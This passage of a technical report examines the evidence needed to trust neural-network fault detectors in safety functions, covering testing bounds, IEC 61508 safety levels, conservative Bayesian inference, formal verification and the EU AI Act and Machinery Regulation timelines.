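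Experiments with different kinds of detectors have had mixed results. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues trained one model on the vibration signal over time and another on its frequencies, and used the difference between the two models' predictions as an uncertainty score. On the Jiangnan data, the error rate averaged over all acceptance rates was 0.29 with this score, compared with 0.36 with the combined model's own entropy. In their 2020 chiller study, Jin, Tan and colleagues also tried one-class SVMs, which detected both slight and severe faults less well than the classifiers did. A weaker detector can still be a useful second check if it catches faults the first one misses, but the researchers did not test the SVMs and classifiers together.

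A plant would need 1,197 independent faults, with at least one of two detectors catching each one, to show directly at 95% confidence that the pair misses less than 0.25% of faults. Few plants have that many faults, so a claim this strong depends on engineering reasons to expect the detectors to fail on different faults.

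## What a safety case can take from these measures

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It states a claim, the evidence for it and the assumptions that connect the two. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) describes how safety work on neural networks uses such an argument to connect separate tests and justify the choice of them.

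Suppose the claim is that a detector misses at most 1% of seal faults on one type of pump at 40–100% load, and the evidence is 299 independent faults caught without a miss. The evidence supports the claim only if the test faults resemble those in service, the pumps stay within the load range, the sensors stay as accurate as they were in the test, and nobody has retrained the network since. A simple limit on the measured load can enforce the load range, and a record of software versions shows whether the network has changed. Showing that the test faults resemble real ones is much harder. If the engineers made the faults by cutting grooves in new seals, the test is weak evidence about seals that wear over several years.

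The claim also has to cover what happens after the network gives its output. Sicking and colleagues give the example of a factory where a network inspects products and refers uncertain cases to a human inspector. The target is for fewer than 1 in 10,000 products to leave the plant with a defect. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 products are defective. On average, the network wrongly accepts 0.5 of them and refers 10 to the inspector, who misses one in ten. The network's own errors are within the target, but an average of 1.5 defective products leave the plant, so the system as a whole fails to meet it.

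### Failure rates and testing time

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that act at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, each level has a band for the probability of a dangerous failure per demand. For functions that act more often or continuously, each level has a band for the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The table also shows how much failure-free testing would support the upper end of each band at 95% confidence.

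| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Demands without a failure | Dangerous failures per hour | Hours without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | 29 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | 299 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | 2,995 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 30 million (3,400 years) |
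| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | 29,956 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 300 million (34,000 years) |

The hours follow from a short calculation. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$T = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

Demonstrating a rate below one dangerous failure in 10 million hours therefore takes about 30 million hours of failure-free testing, or some 3,400 years. A thousand pumps could accumulate that in 3.4 years if they all ran the same version of the network in representative conditions. A single dangerous failure would raise the requirement to 47 million hours. Retraining the network would reset the hours to zero unless the engineers could argue that the old results still apply.

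Testing on deliberately created faults is much faster than waiting for real ones. Suppose a pump develops a dangerous fault once in ten years, and an accident follows only if the detector misses it. A limit of one accident in 10 million hours then allows a miss rate of 0.88%, which a test on 341 independent faults without a miss would support. This approach also assumes that dangerous faults are that rare and that the test faults represent them.

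A very low miss rate is not enough to qualify a detector for a SIL. Each SIL's failure limits cover the complete safety function, including the sensor and the valve that acts on the detector's output, so the network can account for only part of the permitted failures. IEC 61508 also applies failure-rate calculations mainly to random hardware failures. For software, whose errors are systematic, it prescribes development methods that become stricter at higher SILs. A network's errors are systematic too, but many of those methods are meant for programs that people wrote and can read. The 2010 edition of the standard recommends against using AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above.

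### Whether earlier evidence can shorten the test

Butler and Finelli made the original argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also examined two ways to reduce the testing time and rejected both. Reliability-growth models extrapolate from the failures found so far, but at very low failure rates they still need far too much testing. Running several separately written programs helps only if their errors are nearly independent, and confirming that would take an infeasible amount of testing. The same objection applies to ensembles of networks.

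In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer should believe after a run without failures. If the observer starts with no preference among failure rates, the chance of surviving another $s$ hours after $t$ failure-free hours is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

If a detector has worked for a year without a dangerous failure, assessors can give it only an even chance of completing a second such year, unless they held strong beliefs about its reliability before the test. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could justify such beliefs for very low failure rates.

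Later researchers replied by making the prior belief explicit and assuming as little as possible beyond it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) developed this approach, called conservative Bayesian inference, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. In one version, engineers have a prior confidence $\theta$, from design reviews or proofs, that the failure rate is at most $\epsilon$. They want to show that it is at most a less demanding value $p$. In the worst case, the rate is exactly $\epsilon$ if the prior belief is right and only just above $p$ if it is wrong. After $t$ failure-free hours, the confidence that the rate is at most $p$ is therefore at least

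$$\frac{\theta e^{-\epsilon t}}{\theta e^{-\epsilon t}+(1-\theta)e^{-pt}}.$$

For a target of $p = 10^{-7}$ per hour and a prior belief about $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, reaching 95% confidence takes the following testing time.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most $10^{-8}$ | Failure-free hours needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32.7 million | 3,730 |
| 90% | 8.3 million | 950 |
| 94% | 2.1 million | 240 |
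| 95% | 0 | 0 |

The method saves a lot of testing only when the engineers are already nearly convinced. It is still an improvement, because a reviewer can see how much of the final confidence came from the prior and ask what justifies that prior. It is more useful for modest targets, where testing takes months instead of centuries.

Engineers have few grounds for a strong prior about a neural network. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* explains that in conventional certification, reviewers can examine a program's possible execution paths and verify known principles in its structure. This is rarely feasible for a network because it performs so many intermediate calculations, most of which have no meaning of their own.

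### What formal verification adds

Formal verification proves a bound on a trained network's output that holds for every input in a stated range. The simplest method passes ranges through the network layer by layer. If a unit calculates $\max(0,\,2a-b)$, with $a$ between 1 and 2 and $b$ between 0 and 1, its output must lie between 1 and 4. The next layer uses that range as its input, and so on to the final output.

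The bound is always valid but can be very loose. If two units both output the same value $x$ between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, but a method that handles the units separately puts it between −1 and 1. More exact methods track such connections and need more computation. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units each. Later tools such as α,β-CROWN, which has repeatedly won the field's annual competition, handle much larger networks, though usually only for small changes to given inputs.

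Verification could address the danger that an unfamiliar load widens a residual detector's alarm threshold unnoticed. Suppose a proof shows that, for every flow and motor current in the stated range, the predicted pressure is at least 14.6 bar and its predicted standard deviation is at most 0.2 bar. A threshold of 2.576 standard deviations then never exceeds 0.52 bar, so any measured pressure below 14.08 bar must raise an alarm, provided the detector cannot abstain. The proof does not guarantee an alarm for a leak that leaves the pressure at 14.5 bar, and it cannot show that the network's prediction is right.

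Hashemi, Fazlyab and Ruths (2021), in *Performance Bounds for Neural Network Estimators*, used verification to limit the false alarm rate. Their network predicts the next sensor reading from the last $k$ readings, and the detector works in four steps:

1. Draw an ellipse around each past reading that contains the noise-free value with probability $\bar p$.
2. Calculate an ellipse that must contain every prediction the network could make from values inside those ellipses.
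3. Enlarge the result to allow for noise in the next reading.
4. Raise an alarm if the next reading falls outside the enlarged region.

A healthy system can cause a false alarm only if the noise in at least one of the $k+1$ readings exceeds its allowance. If the noise is independent from reading to reading, the false alarm rate is therefore at most

$$1-\bar p^{\,k+1}.$$

The team set $\bar p$ to 95% and tested the detector on two simulated systems.

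| System | Readings used | Proven limit on false alarms | Observed false alarms | Alarm rate during a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slider on a rotating beam | 2 | 14.26% | 0.7% | 27.2% (shaft vibration), 25.4% (sensor offset) |
| Two connected water tanks | 4 | 22.62% | 0% | 58.1% (a fifth of the lower drain blocked) |

The observed false-alarm rates were well below the proven limits. Lowering the beam system's limit to 1% would require noise ellipses about 38% wider, even though its observed rate was already below 1%. With wider ellipses, the detector would miss more faults, and it already raised no alarm for nearly three quarters of the samples with the vibration fault. The proof limits only false alarms, so a detector that never raised any alarm would satisfy it.

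The result also assumes that the sensor noise averages zero and has a known spread, and that the network's prediction error is negligible. Ageing could break the first assumption by making a sensor noisier, and a new load could break the second. Hashemi and colleagues point out that engineers could add an allowance for prediction error, but someone has to determine its size.

Hashemi, Qin and colleagues (2023) offered a way to do this in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Conformal Inference*. They use verification to calculate the range of predictions, then widen that range using conformal prediction on held-out recordings. Instead of assuming a negligible error, the method assumes that the held-out recordings and later ones are exchangeable, so a new operating condition can still invalidate the guarantee.

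### Standards and European law in late 2026

The main international document on neural networks in safety functions is still only advisory. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions. It aims to make developers aware of risk factors, available methods and constraints, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. As a technical report, it sets no requirements for uncertainty scores, operating limits or monitoring.

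A successor, TS 22440, is in preparation. BSI, the British standards body, says its scope includes the same three uses and specific details on machine learning. Comments closed on 11 April 2026 for ISO/IEC's draft *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples of application. A technical specification can set requirements, so the new series could have more authority than the report.

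European law does impose duties, but several start later than planned. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many safety components. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those duties because standards and national authorities were not ready. They were originally due to start in August 2026 for uses named in the act and in August 2027 for products covered by other safety laws. The rules now depend on where the detector is used.

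| Detector as a safety component in | Main rules | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Pressure equipment that requires outside assessment | AI Act together with product law | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery, such as a motor-driven pump | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027, with further AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| Aircraft | Aviation law | AI specifications still at the proposal stage |

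The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust enough for their purpose throughout their life. Providers must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and describe circumstances that could affect performance. They must also keep logs, monitor the system after sale and let people oversee and override it. The act sets no numerical error limit and does not require an uncertainty score for each input. A miss rate with a confidence bound would fit the accuracy requirement directly, while uncertainty scores for individual inputs could help with human oversight if the provider has tested them against real errors.

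A supplier that first sells a water-network detector before 2 December 2027 can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until its design changes significantly. Retraining might count as a significant change, which could discourage suppliers from updating a detector that needs it.

Machinery is covered separately by the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces an older directive, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly briefing. For machines whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, the regulation requires control systems to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space and to allow correction at any time. Software-based safety systems must also record data about their decisions. Safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning need a third-party assessment. It is debatable whether the wording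 about evolving behaviour covers a network whose weights stay fixed after training.

Industry groups asked in a *Joint industry position* for a delay of at least 24 months to the assessment rules for AI. Regulation 2026/1744 did not include this delay, but it removed machinery from the direct scope of most of the AI Act and required the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety organisation, concludes in its analysis *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that a manufacturer should in principle no longer need separate assessments under both laws.

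Aviation has the most detailed guidance on operating limits. In a paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, asks for evidence that an AI system performs its function safely within a declared operational domain. Applicants should explain the domain's limits, test abnormal and edge cases, and show how they will detect data drift and declining performance in service. *CoDANN II*, an earlier report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, includes out-of-distribution inputs and the validation of uncertainty estimates in the safety assessment.

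This guidance is not yet binding. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*). A separate draft concept paper, which was open for comment until 12 August, extends the guidance to advanced automation (EASA, 2026).

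### Three roles for a detector

The evidence a detector needs depends mostly on what happens when it misses a fault.

| Role | After a missed fault | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to maintenance staff | Inspections and protection continue as before | Useful alerts at an acceptable workload, and no reduction in other checks |
| Monitor beside a conventional protection system | The conventional system still acts | No way for the detector to block that system, plus a measured miss rate if the safety case counts on the detector |
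| The protection function itself | Nothing else prevents the harm | Miss rates at the required level for each fault type, enforced operating limits and a safe response to abstention |

**Advice** is the easiest role to justify. Under the new definition in Regulation 2026/1744, an AI system is a safety component if its purpose is to reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of the amended text, explains that AI which only assists users is not automatically high-risk if its failure poses no such danger. Similarly, EASA may not require formal qualification of a software tool if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on the output in safety work without that check.

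An advisory detector can become a safety component without any change to its software. Suppose a plant moves from monthly to six-monthly pump inspections because the detector has raised no alerts. A fault that the detector misses now goes unnoticed for three months on average instead of two weeks. The plant has started to treat the absence of alerts as a sign that the pumps are healthy, so it needs evidence of how often the detector misses faults, as well as evidence that its alerts are useful.

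A monitor running alongside a conventional protection system can add safety without meeting the whole safety target alone. It should be able to trigger a shutdown but never prevent one. If it abstains, the conventional system remains in place, so an imperfect uncertainty score does limited harm. False shutdowns still matter because stopping and restarting a plant carries risks.

The safety case may also count on the monitor to reduce risk. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs once a year and the conventional system fails to respond to 1% of them, which gives one accident in 100 years. Adding a monitor that misses 10% of faults would reduce this to one accident in 1,000 years if the two systems failed independently. If half of the conventional system's failures came from a pressure sensor that both systems use, the monitor would miss those faults too, and there would be one accident in about 180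 years.

IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, limits an ordinary control system to a tenfold reduction in risk. A detector that runs on such a system could therefore claim a miss rate no lower than 10%. Detecting 29 independent faults without a miss would support that claim. Some plants could collect that many faults, but they would also have to show that the detector still works when the conventional system fails.

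The protection function needs much stronger evidence. At SIL 2, the zero-error bound requires 299 independent demands, and making a separate claim for each fault type multiplies that number. The field studies of the wind turbine and the aircraft engine had no confirmed faults, so they could not support even a SIL 1 claim, which requires 29 demands.

Abstention is also harder to handle in this role. On a healthy pump, Mohammadi and colleagues' rule would flag roughly 14 routine readings a day as out of range. A protection system cannot shut the pump down each time, and waiting for several flags in a row would delay the response to a real fault. For an aircraft engine, an immediate shutdown may not be safe. Handing the decision to a person works only if that person has the time and information to make it, and EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

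### Claims and the assumptions behind them

The table lists the claims that a safety case might make about a detector, with the measure that engineers offer for each.

| Claim | Measure offered | Assumption that must hold | How engineers can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The miss rate is below a limit in the tested conditions | Binomial upper bound, or a conformal limit that holds on average | The test faults are independent draws from the conditions of use (for the conformal limit, exchangeable with later faults) | Count separate machines and faults, not windows, and compare test faults with real ones |
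| This output is correct | Class probability, predicted variance or ensemble disagreement | The input belongs to a group of similar cases with a measured error rate | Measure errors within the group, since the single output stays uncertain until someone inspects the machine |
| The detector flags unfamiliar inputs | Epistemic variance, entropy or distance in feature space | Every relevant change moves the score above its limit | Withhold known faults and loads from training, which leaves unanticipated ones untested |
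| Performance holds after a shift | Weighted conformal prediction, or calibration from the old conditions | For weighting, the new mix of inputs is known and readings keep their meaning; for old calibration, the errors and scores keep their relationship | Test on labelled faults from the new conditions |
| False alarms stay below a limit on a healthy machine | Formal bound on the network's predictions | The noise model is right and the prediction error is negligible or has its own bound | Measure sensor noise and prediction errors regularly on a machine known to be healthy |
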